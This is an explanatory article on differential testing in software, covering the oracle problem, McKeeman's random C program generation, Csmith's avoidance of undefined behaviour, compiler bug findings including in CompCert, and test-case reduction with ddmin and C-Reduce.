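# Differential testing from compilers to deep learning systems

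## Testing a program without knowing the right answer

Differential testing is a method of finding faults in software without knowing the correct output beforehand. A tester gives the same input to two or more systems that should produce the same output, then investigates any differences. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method under this name after using it on C compilers at the computer maker Digital. Researchers have since applied it to JavaScript engines, blockchain software, neural networks and language models.

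A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers can also optimise, which means rearranging the code so that it runs faster without changing what it computes. GCC and Clang are two widely used compilers for the language C. A neural network is a function made up of many simple arithmetic steps, and its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually on examples. A language model is a neural network that works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on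 the same question can therefore produce different tokens at any point, and because each choice depends on the tokens before it, the final answers can be quite different.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a way to judge whether the output is correct. This way of judging is called a test oracle, a term that goes back to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle can be a formal specification, a table of known answers, or a person who knows what the program should do. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that researchers have made much more progress in automating the choice of inputs than in automating the judgment of outputs.

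A program that adds up all the prime numbers below ten billion must sum about 455 million of them, and the total has 19 digits. No tester can confirm that figure by hand. A small case is easy to check (the primes below ten are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17), but passing it proves little. If the program keeps its running total in a 32-bit variable that can hold values only up to about 4.3 billion, the total starts again from zero beyond that. The program will be right for every small limit, but for a limit of one million it will print 3,190,663,655 instead of 37,550,402,023. Unlike a crash, which is always wrong, this output would look plausible to a tester who did not know how many digits to expect.

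In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if deciding whether its output is correct would take extraordinary effort. Her best-known class of non-testable programs consists of those that people write because they don't know the answer.

Davis and Weyuker proposed getting around this difficulty with a pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes independently for the same task, perhaps in another programming language. For the sum of primes, one team might test each number by trying possible divisors, while the other strikes out the multiples of each prime from a long list. If only one team used a 32-bit total, the two sums will differ once the limit is high enough for that total to overflow. The second program is called a "pseudo" oracle because it has no more authority than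 the first. When the results differ, the tester knows that something is wrong but still has to find out where.

A pseudo-oracle can also have faults. Hoffman (1998), in *A Taxonomy for Test Oracles*, points out that an oracle predicting everything a program does must be at least as complex as the program. The better the oracle predicts the program's behavior, the more likely a difference between their outputs is to come from a fault in the oracle.

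### What counts as a disagreement

Let f₁, …, fₙ be the systems under comparison, let D be the set of valid inputs, and let ~ be the comparison rule, the rule that settles when two outputs count as the same. A disagreement is an input x in D for which

fᵢ(x) ≁ fⱼ(x) for at least one pair of systems i and j.

Differential testing searches for inputs on which programs that should agree produce different outputs, and examines the differences it finds. For two deterministic programs whose outputs should be exactly equal, such an input is what *Mokav* (2024), which presents a test generator built on language models, calls a difference exposing test.

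Each part of the definition leaves decisions to the tester. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists them for the comparison of two programs. The tester must state which inputs are admissible, because a difference on any other input proves nothing. "Output" may include error messages, changes to files or to data that the caller can see, and whether the program stops at all, as well as the returned value. The tester must also state what the programs may assume about clocks, databases and outside services, and how long to wait before giving up on a run. Kachroo and colleagues require the tester to make all these decisions before the comparison starts, so that nobody can change them afterwards to dismiss a disagreement.

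The comparison rule may be exact equality, but for decimal numbers it is more often a tolerance. If the order of a list does not matter, the tester can sort both lists before comparing them. A rule that is too strict produces false alarms, in which the outputs disagree but no system is at fault, while one that is too loose hides real faults. With more than two systems, a tolerance can also leave "the majority answer" without a clear meaning. If the tolerance is 0.01, an output of 1.000 matches 1.008, and 1.008 matches 1.016, but 1.000 does not match 1.016, so the outputs do not fall into distinct groups.

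### From a disagreement to a fault

If the specification, the statement of what the systems should do, allows exactly one output y for the input x, then a disagreement between two systems means at least one of them is wrong. If both were correct, f₁(x) and f₂(x) would both equal y. The same reasoning applies to n systems whose outputs are grouped by exact equality. At most one group can be correct, so if the largest group has m members, at least n − m systems are wrong.

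A tolerance weakens the argument slightly. If the specification accepts any value within 0.01 of the true one, two acceptable outputs can differ by as much as 0.02. The comparison rule must then allow differences of up to 0.02, or it will flag some pairs of correct answers.

Agreement between systems does not prove that their output is correct, since they may all have made the same mistake. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), which uses differential testing to choose among programs that language models write, therefore treats agreement only as a sign that the output is likely to be correct. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Agreement can be unsound as an oracle, because the systems may share an error, and incomplete, because it may raise a false alarm by rejecting correct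 output.

How far a tester can rely on the method depends on four conditions.

The systems must share a specification, and the input must be one that it covers. Often the specification is loose. *Jas* (2026) describes five implementations of one application that share a specification. Their output may differ because one of them has a bug, because the specification permits more than one reasonable reading, or both. Sometimes there is no written specification, and the second program serves as one. Muehlboeck and Henzinger use this approach to monitor programs while they run. Without a written specification, the tester learns only that the two programs differ. Kachroo and colleagues took 331 program repairs that had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and compared them with the reference repairs. Execution confirmed that 94 behaved differently. Some such differences are regressions,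 where the candidate repair has lost behaviour that the reference has. In others the candidate does something extra, and whether that is welcome depends on what the task required.

Outputs must also be repeatable, because if a system can give different outputs for the same input, a difference between two systems may be due to chance. *Random Generation of Small Quantitative Automata for Algorithm Debugging* (2026) lists this requirement among the main limitations of its testing framework. Running each system twice on the same input is a quick check, though it will miss rare variation. Where randomness is part of the design, testers can compare statistical properties of many runs, which takes more computing and gives a less definite result.

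Differential testing requires each input to have one acceptable answer, or the tester to have a rule for recognising equivalent answers. In a C example from John Regehr's blog post *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, a program calls a function with two arguments. Evaluating the first argument sets a variable to 1, evaluating the second sets it to 2, and the program then returns the variable. The C standard doesn't specify which argument is evaluated first, so both compilers were correct when GCC's version returned 1 and Clang's returned 2. No rule for comparing outputs can fix this, because returning 1 instead of 2 would be a serious bug in another program. The tester has to exclude programs like this one from the test inputs. In practice, people meet the problem at the end of the process, when they sort through the disagreements. *SmartOracle* (2026) calls that stage the critical challenge,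 since a difference may be a real bug, an artefact of undefined behaviour, or a harmless variation within a gap in the specification.

Finally, the systems must not share their faults. If they do, a disagreement still shows that at least one system is wrong, but the tester can no longer trust agreement or rely on a majority vote to identify the faulty one. Independent authorship does not guarantee separate faults. Knight and Leveson showed in 1986 that programmers working separately make coinciding errors, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found the same of AI coding agents. One common cause is a passage in the specification that everybody misreads in the same way. Differential testing cannot detect such a misreading, as *SPECA* (2026) points out in a study of Ethereum software.

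### Three ways to choose the systems

Compiler testers distinguish three set-ups, which *Solsmith* (2025), a paper on testing compilers for the blockchain language Solidity, calls cross-compilation, cross-optimization and cross-version. All three apply well beyond compilers, and each differs from ordinary regression testing in a different way. A regression test runs the current program on a fixed list of inputs and compares the outputs with stored results. This detects changes, but as McKeeman remarks, knowing that a result has not changed is useless unless the result was correct to begin with.

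Comparing independent implementations, such as GCC and Clang, comes closest to the original pseudo-oracle. The reference output comes from other people's code, so an old error in one program does not become the standard for its later versions. Testers can also generate as many new inputs as they need, because the other implementation provides an output to compare for each one. The drawback is that separate teams make different choices where the specification allows them to. *Compiler Optimization Testing Based on Optimization-Guided Equivalence Transformations* (2025) adds that the method can test only features that all the compilers implement consistently.

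A tester with a single implementation can run it under different settings, for instance one compiler with optimisation switched off and then on, or the same program on two kinds of hardware. This comparison uses no earlier result, because both outputs come from the same version of the program. Differences of interpretation between teams can't cause a disagreement, so a disagreement suggests a fault in whatever the setting controls. But the two runs share most of their code, and a fault in the shared part will usually affect both alike. For example, the comparison can miss an error in the part of a compiler that reads the source text before optimisation begins.

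Of the forms of differential testing, comparing a new version of a program with an old one is the most like regression testing, since both use past behaviour as the standard. Regression tests rely on stored results, but here the old program can still be run, so engineers can compare the versions on inputs that nobody thought of earlier, including large samples of real data. Gulzar, Zhu and Han (2019), in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where "differential testing" means this kind of comparison. About 70 per cent used a baseline version that was in production or that the team had marked as good. Around 21 per cent stored the output of such a version and compared against that, so the two methods overlap in practice. Engineers also complained of noisy and unstable results.

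Comparing a new version of a program with the old one will not reveal faults that both versions share. The old version is also a poor guide to intended changes. Barr and colleagues distinguish repairs and additions, which should leave the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged, from changes to the requirements. When the requirements change, some of the old answers become wrong, and a disagreement between the versions may be what the developers wanted.

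### Was 1900 a leap year?

Under the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. Three programmers each write a routine, A, B and C, that takes a year and returns yes or no. A and B follow the full rule, but C checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, because its programmer forgot the rest.

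For 1900, A and B return no and C returns yes. A year cannot both be and not be a leap year, so the tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the calendar. With three systems, the tester can also suspect the one that disagrees with the other two, as testers of JavaScript engines do in the procedure that *JEST* (2021) describes. Here that system is C, which is in fact wrong.

The choice of input matters, however. The short rule and the full rule give the same answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024. They disagree only in century years not divisible by 400, which occur three times in every 400 years. If the tester draws years at random from a 400-year span, 100 draws have about a 53 per cent chance of including at least one of the three, and 1,000 draws are almost certain to. A tester who uses only years from 1901 to 2099 will never see a disagreement.

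If B contains the same mistake as C, A returns no for 1900 while B and C return yes. The disagreement still shows that at least one routine is wrong. But A, the only correct routine, is now outvoted, and a developer who trusted the majority would add the error to A. If A had also omitted the exception, all three would return yes and the tester would see no disagreement.

*JEST* offers a partial safeguard. It generates tests from a machine-readable version of the language standard and, when most engines fail a test, also checks the standard for an error. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) explains another weakness of voting, which arises when a question has several correct answers. If four out of ten programs share one wrong output and the other six are split evenly between two correct outputs, the wrong output wins with four votes, against three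 for each correct output.

The leap-year error also occurs in real software. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, and according to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, Multiplan and Excel adopted the same assumption so that worksheets could move between the programs. Excel still accepts 29 February 1900, although it handles other century years, such as 2100, correctly. This is a fault if the specification is the calendar, but not if it is compatibility with Lotus, which Excel's makers intended. Microsoft argues that correcting it now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by a day. If a test compared these three programs with a new spreadsheet that used the correct calendar, the majority vote would go against the new spreadsheet, three to one.

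## Random C programs and disagreeing compilers, 1998 to 2011

C compilers suited differential testing well. C has had a standard since 1989, many organisations have written compilers for it, and most C programs give the same output every time they run. But testers lacked a supply of inputs, because a compiler takes a whole program as input and a random string of characters is almost never a program.

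### Seven levels of test input

A compiler first splits the text into words and symbols. It then checks that they form a grammatical program, and next that the program declares its variables and combines their types properly. After these checks, it optimises the code and produces machine instructions. If an early stage rejects the input, the later stages never run, so the test can't reveal bugs in them. McKeeman therefore ranked test inputs by how deep into the compiler they reach.

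| Level | Test input | What the group at Digital saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | A compiler crashed because a line was too long for its buffer |
| 2 | Valid words and symbols in random order | A compiler could not read a hexadecimal number with many leading zeros |
| 3 | Grammatical programs | A compiler rejected the legal expression `1==1==1` |
| 4 | Grammatical programs with declared variables and matching types | Some programs compiled and ran, which gave the first interesting comparisons of output |
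| 5 | Programs that obey every rule a compiler can check without running them | Most compiled and ran, but many stopped on a division by zero |
| 6 | Programs that also break no rule while running | The remaining differences were more likely to be real bugs |
| 7 | Random code inside a partly written program | The programs printed enough output to make differences visible |

From level 2 up, the generator used a stochastic grammar, a set of rules for building text in which every rule has a probability. One rule might turn an expression into a single variable, and another into two expressions joined by a plus sign. The generator started with a symbol for the whole program and kept replacing symbols, choosing among the rules at random, until only C text remained.

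The probabilities need care, because a rule that puts expressions inside expressions can go on for ever. Suppose the generator picks the plus rule with probability p and a single variable otherwise. If L is the average number of symbols in the finished expression, then

L = p(2L + 1) + (1 − p), which gives L = 1/(1 − 2p).

At p = 0.4 the average expression has 5 symbols, and at p = 0.49 it has 50. At p = 0.6 the formula gives −5, an impossible length, because some expressions never end. To avoid this, McKeeman solves one such equation for each symbol in the grammar and uses the probabilities only if every length is finite and not negative.

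Random programs often divide by zero, since many C operators produce only 0 or 1. Other illegal operations, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has, allow correct compilers to give different results. The group at Digital checked for these operations only after compilers disagreed, because ruling them out in advance would have excluded some valid C too. The tool then generated the same program again with a checking function in place of each arithmetic operator, and discarded the program if a check failed.

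A program can also compute a wrong value without printing it, so at level 7 the generator started from a partly written program that ended by printing its variables. The program printed only a few significant digits of floating-point numbers, to keep most rounding differences from counting as disagreements.

The tool sorted the results into four folders. A test went into "crash" if the compiler under test crashed, and into "loop" if that compiler never finished. It went into "abend", short for abnormal end, if some runs ended abnormally and others did not, and into "diff" if every program ran to completion but the outputs differed. When one of the comparison compilers crashed or looped, the tool discarded the test, because the group's job was to debug Digital's compiler. A script shortened each saved test before a person looked at it.

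The tests exposed new bugs every day, mostly in the comparison compilers. One compiler gave a wrong answer for `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which equals 1 for every integer x.

### Unwelcome bug reports

The developers whose software McKeeman tested objected that nobody would write such programs, that the errors were unimportant, and that they already had plenty of real ones to fix. McKeeman thought these complaints had substance. A team with a long list of known bugs gains little from finding more. The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare told the group during a visit, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that the method works best on software with few known faults, where a team can run millions of tests and spend its effort only on the rare failures.

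McKeeman also suggested using differential testing to measure compiler quality. A tester would run a million programs through competing compilers, treat the majority answer as correct, and count each compiler's failures per million runs. The makers of a compiler with a poor score could then fix it or prove the majority wrong.

When a company replaces an old compiler, its customers' programs may depend on what the old one did, including its mistakes. McKeeman therefore proposed comparing the new compiler with the old one and flagging every changed result, whether or not the new result was correct, so that the company could see what its customers might notice.

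### Programs with only one meaning

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, write that McKeeman was the first they know of to acknowledge that random C programs for compiler testing should avoid undefined behaviour, where the C standard lets a compiler do anything. McKeeman's tool caught only a small part of this behaviour. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including division by zero and signed integer overflow. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options and need not choose the same one each time.

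Yang (2014), in *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers*, gives this example:

```c
int a[2] = {0, 0};
int x = 0;
a[x] = ++x;
printf("%d %d", a[0], a[1]);
```

The third line raises x from 0 to 1 and stores the 1 in the array `a` at position x. C does not specify whether the program looks up the position before or after x changes. If it looks up the position first, the 1 goes into `a[0]` and the program prints "1 0"; otherwise, the 1 goes into `a[1]` and it prints "0 1". The C standard leaves the behavior of such a statement undefined, so two correct compilers can produce programs that print different results.

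Even a single compiler can treat undefined behaviour inconsistently. Yang and colleagues found that GCC, Intel's compiler and LLVM (which includes Clang) all evaluated `(x+1) > x` as true, but also computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer, which would make the comparison false. A test program that overflows can therefore print different results at different optimisation levels without any bug in the compiler.

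Compiler developers rejected these false alarms, and the testers lost credibility with the people whose help they needed. A generator could avoid most of the hazards by leaving out risky features (a program without arrays can never read past the end of one), but such simple programs would exercise little of the optimiser. The group at the University of Utah wanted complex programs that still had only one meaning, so it expanded an older generator of about 1,600 lines into Csmith, which has about 40,000.

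### How Csmith writes a program

Csmith first generates some data types and then starts writing a function. It selects each next piece of code at random from a table of probabilities. In the default settings that Yang lists, for-loops and if-else statements each have a probability of 15 per cent, and assignments have at least 40 per cent. A filter then checks whether the selection is acceptable at that point. For example, a `continue` statement, which skips to the next round of a loop, is allowed only inside a loop. If the filter rejects the selection, Csmith draws again.

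When a statement needs a variable or function, Csmith uses an existing one or creates a new one. To create a function, it pauses work on the current function, writes the new one, and then resumes. It generates the parts of a complex statement recursively, so for an if-else statement it generates a condition and two blocks of code.

Csmith checks each new piece of code for several hazards before keeping it. One involves pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data. Csmith tracks everything each pointer might refer to, and discards code that might follow a null pointer, which refers to nothing, or a pointer to a variable that no longer exists.

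Csmith also records which variables each expression may read or change. Suppose it has written `p +` and is about to add a call to a function that may change p. The sum would then depend on whether the program reads p before or after the call, so Csmith drops the call and tries something else. It eventually finds a valid choice because it always has some chance of picking a constant, which conflicts with nothing.

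Loops complicate the pointer check. A loop might begin by storing a number through the pointer p and later set p to null. Both statements look safe when Csmith writes them, but on the loop's second pass, the program will try to store a number through a null pointer. Csmith repeats the full analysis when it finishes writing the loop, and deletes code from the end of the loop until the program is safe. Yang and colleagues report that this was about three times faster than running the full analysis before adding each piece of code.

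Csmith cannot always predict the numbers a program will compute, so it builds some of the checks into the program. It replaces risky arithmetic operators with wrapper functions. The wrapper for division returns the dividend if the divisor is zero. It does the same for −2,147,483,648 divided by −1, because the true result is one more than the largest 32-bit signed integer. These answers are mathematically wrong, but the comparison only requires that every correct compiler produce the same ones, which they do. Csmith also keeps array positions in range, for instance by dividing a position by the array's length and using the remainder.

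Just before it ends, the finished program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables (those that every function can use), excluding pointers. A miscompilation that changes any of these final values will normally change the checksum, but a wrong value that the program later overwrites will go unnoticed. Yang considered also printing checksums at intermediate points but decided against it, partly because the extra code might change how the compiler treats the program and so hide other bugs.

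### Comparing the checksums

The testers compiled each program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels, and compared the checksums. When they had enough results, they took a majority vote. About 10 per cent of Csmith's programs never seemed to finish, so the testers stopped them after a time limit. Yang and colleagues found a clear majority in every vote, and never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result.

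The third kind of freedom in the C standard is implementation-defined behaviour, where each compiler may make its own choice but must document it. The standard has 114 kinds of such behaviour, including the size of an integer. Csmith's programs can print different checksums on a desktop processor with 32-bit integers and on a small embedded chip with 16-bit ones, even if both compilers are correct. The group therefore compared only compilers that made the same choices.

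Csmith has bugs of its own, and when it generates an ambiguous program, the result at first looks like a compiler bug. The Csmith team checked suspicious programs by hand before reporting them, and could also have Csmith insert checks of its pointer analysis into the programs it generated. According to the team's blog post *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?*, they found ten or more compiler bugs for each bug in Csmith. Yang counts only four reports that developers rejected because the test program was invalid, and none after 2010.

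Csmith's safety rules also restrict the programs it can generate. *CsmithEdge*, a later extension, argues that this may limit the bugs Csmith can find. It relaxes some of the rules at random and then uses other tools to look for undefined behaviour in the generated programs, a return to McKeeman's approach of generating first and checking afterwards.

### What the testers found

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. The group estimates that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. The totals cannot be used to rank the compilers, because the group spent most of its time on GCC and LLVM, whose developers responded to reports. The makers of commercial compilers were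 less welcoming, so the group usually reported a few bugs to them and moved on.

One of the LLVM bugs involved the condition `(x==0)||(x<-3)`, which is true if x is 0 or less than −3. LLVM has a rule that shortens `(x==c1)||(x<c2)` to `x<c2` when c1 is less than c2, because the first half is then redundant. Here c1 is 0 and c2 is −3, so the rule does not apply. But LLVM compared the two constants as unsigned numbers, a format in which the bits of −3 represent a very large positive number. It therefore treated 0 as the smaller and shortened the condition to `x<-3`, which is false when x is 0. Mistakes like this one, in the check that decides whether an optimisation is safe, were the most common cause of the bugs the group found.

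Of the 79 GCC bugs, 49 were in the middle part of the compiler, which does most of the optimising. Programmers sometimes switch off optimisation to avoid compiler bugs, but 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even then.

Some of the bugs mattered in practice, despite the old objection that nobody would write such programs. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until somebody fixes them. People also ran into the same bugs in ordinary code. Yang describes a GCC bug that the group reported in March 2011, in which writing to one field of a data structure could overwrite adjacent data in memory. In February 2012 Linux developers reported that this bug had caused GCC to miscompile the Btrfs file system, which then overwrote a lock that keeps simultaneous operations from interfering with each other.

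Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues tested the objection more systematically in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019). They took 27 LLVM miscompilation bugs found by Csmith and other random testing tools, and 18 from users or formal verification. For each bug, they compiled 309 Debian packages, over ten million lines of code, with the compiler versions just before and just after the fix. Almost half of the bugs from random testing changed the machine code of at least one package, though usually only a tiny part of it. The bugs from random testing caused two failures in the packages' own tests, and the other 18 caused one. The developers were right that most of these bugs rarely affect ordinary software, but the same was true of the bugs users had reported.

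### Program size and code coverage

Yang and colleagues checked whether short test programs, which are easier for developers to understand, also find more bugs. They ran Csmith for 24 hours at each of several program sizes and counted the distinct crash errors, using the compilers' internal error messages to tell them apart. Programs averaging 81 kilobytes found the most. The group suggests that a large program combines more features in ways that can expose compiler bugs, and that it spreads the compiler's startup time over more code. Beyond that size, both Csmith and the compilers became too slow. Programs of 81 kilobytes are much too long to send to a developer, so the group had to shorten each one before reporting it.

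In a week-long comparison with four older generators on identical machines, Csmith found 86 distinct crash errors. The best of the others found 33, and McKeeman's found 9.

The group expected Csmith's success to show up in code coverage, the share of a compiler's source code that runs during testing, which McKeeman had also suggested using random programs to raise. But when Yang and colleagues added 10,000 Csmith programs to the compilers' own tests, the share of lines that ran rose only from 75.13 to 75.58 per cent for GCC and from 74.54 to 74.69 per cent for Clang. They concluded that these measures were probably too shallow to capture what Csmith does. For example, a test of the LLVM bug above with the constants 2 and 5 runs the faulty comparison but gets the right answer, because signed and unsigned comparisons differ only when a negative number is involved. The line therefore counts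 as covered even though the test misses the bug. Yang also suggests that GCC and LLVM developers may have raised the baseline, since they usually added the shortened Csmith programs to their own test suites.

### Six CPU-years on a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, checked by a program called a proof assistant. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that the proof covers C programs that compile successfully and run without undefined behaviour. For these programs, the assembly code (a readable form of machine instructions) must have the same observable behaviour as the source program.

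Csmith found errors even in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. CompCert 1.6 miscompiled `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison should give 1, but CompCert's code returned 0. Yang and colleagues traced this bug and five similar ones to the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not yet cover. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to include the faulty conversions between number types.

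Another fault was in CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but CompCert could produce an instruction that was invalid on the real one. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, caught the mistake. Monniaux and Boulmé list other parts that the proof assumes are correct, including the core of the proof assistant and the software that turns the proved code into a working compiler. Differential testing runs all these parts together, so it can catch an error in any of them.

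By early 2011, the group had tested CompCert for about six CPU-years. The version then in development was the only compiler in which Csmith found no miscompilations. It had none of the bugs in the optimising middle section that Csmith had found in every other compiler, which is good evidence that CompCert's proof worked. The evidence does not cover all of C, because the Csmith of 2011 generated no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers. Yang also had to restrict it further to produce only programs that CompCert accepted.

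### A million programs and 21 compiler versions

Yang and colleagues also examined how GCC and LLVM had changed over several years. They generated a million programs and compiled each with ten versions of LLVM and eleven of GCC, at five optimisation levels. They counted a test only if every compiler stopped within five minutes and every compiled program stopped within five seconds. The experiment took about a week and a half on 20 machines. The following table gives some of the results, with failure rates converted to failures per million tests, the unit McKeeman had proposed.

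| Version | Crashes per million | Distinct internal errors | Miscompilations per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM 1.9 | 45,560 | 27 | 2,058 |
| LLVM 2.4 | 6,804 | 12 | 75,420 |
| LLVM 2.8 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| GCC 3.0.0 | 91,050 | 10 | 416 |
| GCC 3.1.0 | 2,046 | 11 | 147 |
| GCC 4.2.0 | 55,670 | 6 | 379 |
| GCC 4.5.0 | 3 | 0 | 54 |

The crash rates of GCC and LLVM each fell by a factor of more than a thousand between the first and last versions, but progress was uneven. GCC got much worse with version 4.0.0, which made major changes to its internals, and LLVM 2.4 miscompiled about 7.5 per cent of the tests.

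These figures measure how often a compiler fails on programs generated by Csmith, not how many bugs it has. GCC 4.2.0 crashed 27 times as often as GCC 3.1.0 but with fewer distinct internal errors. A single bug can cause thousands of failures if Csmith often generates the code that triggers it, and a serious bug in floating-point arithmetic would not have appeared at all. Yang and colleagues note that they could make the crash rate as high as they liked by having Csmith favour code that triggers known bugs. Counting distinct internal errors has a different weakness. These errors come from checks that developers write into the compiler, so a compiler with fewer checks reports fewer errors. LLVM had about one check per 100 lines of code and GCC one per 250.

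The improvement also came partly from the testing itself. During the period the experiment covers, LLVM's developers fixed 113 crash bugs and 55 miscompilation bugs that the group had reported, so the later versions already had fixes for faults that Csmith finds easily. Yang gives three possible reasons for the falling crash rates, which the experiment cannot separate: better compilers in general, the repair of the reported bugs, and the chance that Csmith had little left to find in the code it could reach.

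The group could not even estimate how many distinct bugs caused the miscompilations. A crash usually comes with an error message that points to a place in the compiler, but a miscompiled program only prints the wrong checksum. In everyday testing, they reported one miscompilation at a time, waited for the developers to fix it, and checked whether the next program on their list still failed.

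## Reducing failing inputs and recognising duplicates, 1998 to 2026

A random tester can find hundreds or thousands of failing programs overnight, but in their raw form they are nearly useless to compiler maintainers. Csmith's programs often exceed 100 kilobytes, and very little of that text relates to the bug. Most of the programs also trigger the same bugs as others. *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,235 Csmith programs that GCC 4.3.0 miscompiles, which together trigger only 29 different bugs.

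Chen, Groce and colleagues (2013) found in *Taming Compiler Fuzzers* that, over a few days of testing, some bugs turned up thousands of times more often than others. A developer who picks ten failing programs at random will probably see the same few bugs, and may never reach a bug that only one program triggers. Chen and colleagues knew of several industrial compiler developers who had stopped using Csmith while it was still finding bugs, because sorting through its output took more effort than they thought worthwhile.

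### Shortening a program by trial and error

The script that shortened failing programs for McKeeman's group used 23 transformations, such as removing a statement, deleting a pair of matching braces or changing a constant to 1. After each change it ran the test again, and it undid the change if the problem had gone away. It repeated the full set of transformations until a whole cycle left the program unchanged. According to McKeeman, a program of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. This was worthwhile for the group because a person would otherwise have had to analyse the long program.

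These transformations worked only on C. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, published a method for any kind of input. One of their examples was the web browser Mozilla, whose bug database in July 1999 held more than 370 open reports that nobody had yet simplified. The managers had appealed for volunteers, and anyone who simplified 20 reports would get a T-shirt signed by the engineers. Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm, ddmin, does this work automatically. It treats the input as a list of elements, which may be characters, lines or larger units, and proceeds as follows:

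1. Divide the input into n pieces of similar size, starting with n = 2. Test each piece on its own. If one still produces the failure, keep only that piece and start again with n = 2.
2. If no single piece produces the failure, test the input with each piece removed in turn. If the failure survives one of these removals, keep the shorter input, lower n by one (but not below 2) and go back to step 1.
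3. If nothing has worked, double n, up to the number of elements, and go back to step 1. Stop when every piece is a single element and none can go.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) traces the algorithm on an eight-line program that fails only when lines 1 and 8 are both present. In the table, "1278" means the program with only lines 1, 2, 7 and 8.

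| n | Programs tested, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1234, 5678 | No failure |
| 4 | 12, 34, 56, 78, 345678, 125678 | 125678 fails, so lines 3 and 4 go |
| 3 | 12, 56, 78, 5678, 1278 | 1278 fails, so lines 5 and 6 go |
| 2 | 12, 78 | No failure |
| 4 | 1, 2, 7, 8, 278, 178 | 178 fails, so line 2 goes |
| 3 | 1, 7, 8, 78, 18 | 18 fails, so line 7 goes |
| 2 | 1, 8 | No failure, and the algorithm stops |

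If the failure depended on a single line, ddmin could throw away half of the program in each round. Here the first cut separates lines 1 and 8, so neither half fails, and the algorithm progresses only by removing small pieces from the middle. It runs 28 tests, but 12 repeat earlier ones, so a tool that stores its results needs to run only 16.

The result is what Zeller and Hildebrandt call 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A 1-minimal input is not always the smallest failing input. If a C program contains an unnecessary pair of parentheses, removing either one alone leaves a program that does not compile, so a reducer that deletes one character at a time will keep both. To be sure of finding the smallest input, a tool would have to try essentially every subset of the elements. Eight lines have 256 subsets, and each additional line doubles that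 number.

The ddmin algorithm worked well enough on Mozilla. It reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the browser during printing to the single tag `<SELECT>` in 57 tests. In another case, it reduced a crash-causing sequence of 95 user actions to three.

### C-Reduce and the interestingness test

Csmith's developers first tried a line-based version of delta debugging that many compiler developers used. It got stuck while the programs were still much larger than what a person could reduce them to by hand. Deleting stretches of text can't simplify a program whose parts depend on one another. To remove a parameter from a function, for example, a tool must also remove the matching argument from every call.

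*Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs* (Regehr, Chen and colleagues, 2012) therefore introduced C-Reduce, which combines line removal with many transformations that follow the structure of C. It can drop a function parameter everywhere at once, replace a call with the body of the function, or turn `a+b` into `a`. C-Reduce applies a transformation at the first possible place and checks the resulting program, called a variant. If the variant still triggers the bug, it becomes the new starting point. If not, C-Reduce discards it and moves to the next place. After the last transformation, C-Reduce repeats the whole sequence until a full round no longer makes the program smaller, a state called a fixpoint.

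A transformation may temporarily make the program longer. Copying a function's body into the place that calls it adds text, but C-Reduce may then be able to delete the function and much of the copied code. Regehr explains in *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)* that the steps likely to remove the most code, such as deleting entire functions, must come first, because otherwise the tool could spend days or weeks shrinking numbers in a huge file.

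C-Reduce relies on the user to define the bug by supplying a small program, called an interestingness test, that accepts or rejects each variant. For a crash, the test may only need to look for a particular error message. For a miscompilation, it has to repeat the differential test. It must check that the C standard gives the variant a definite meaning, that the suspect compiler and a reference compiler can both compile it, and that both resulting programs finish within a time limit. It then compares their behaviour. To save time, Regehr recommends starting with the quickest checks and those that variants most often fail.

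If an interestingness test has a gap, C-Reduce will usually find a variant that passes because of it. It is easy to accidentally write a test that accepts an empty file, in which case C-Reduce returns one.

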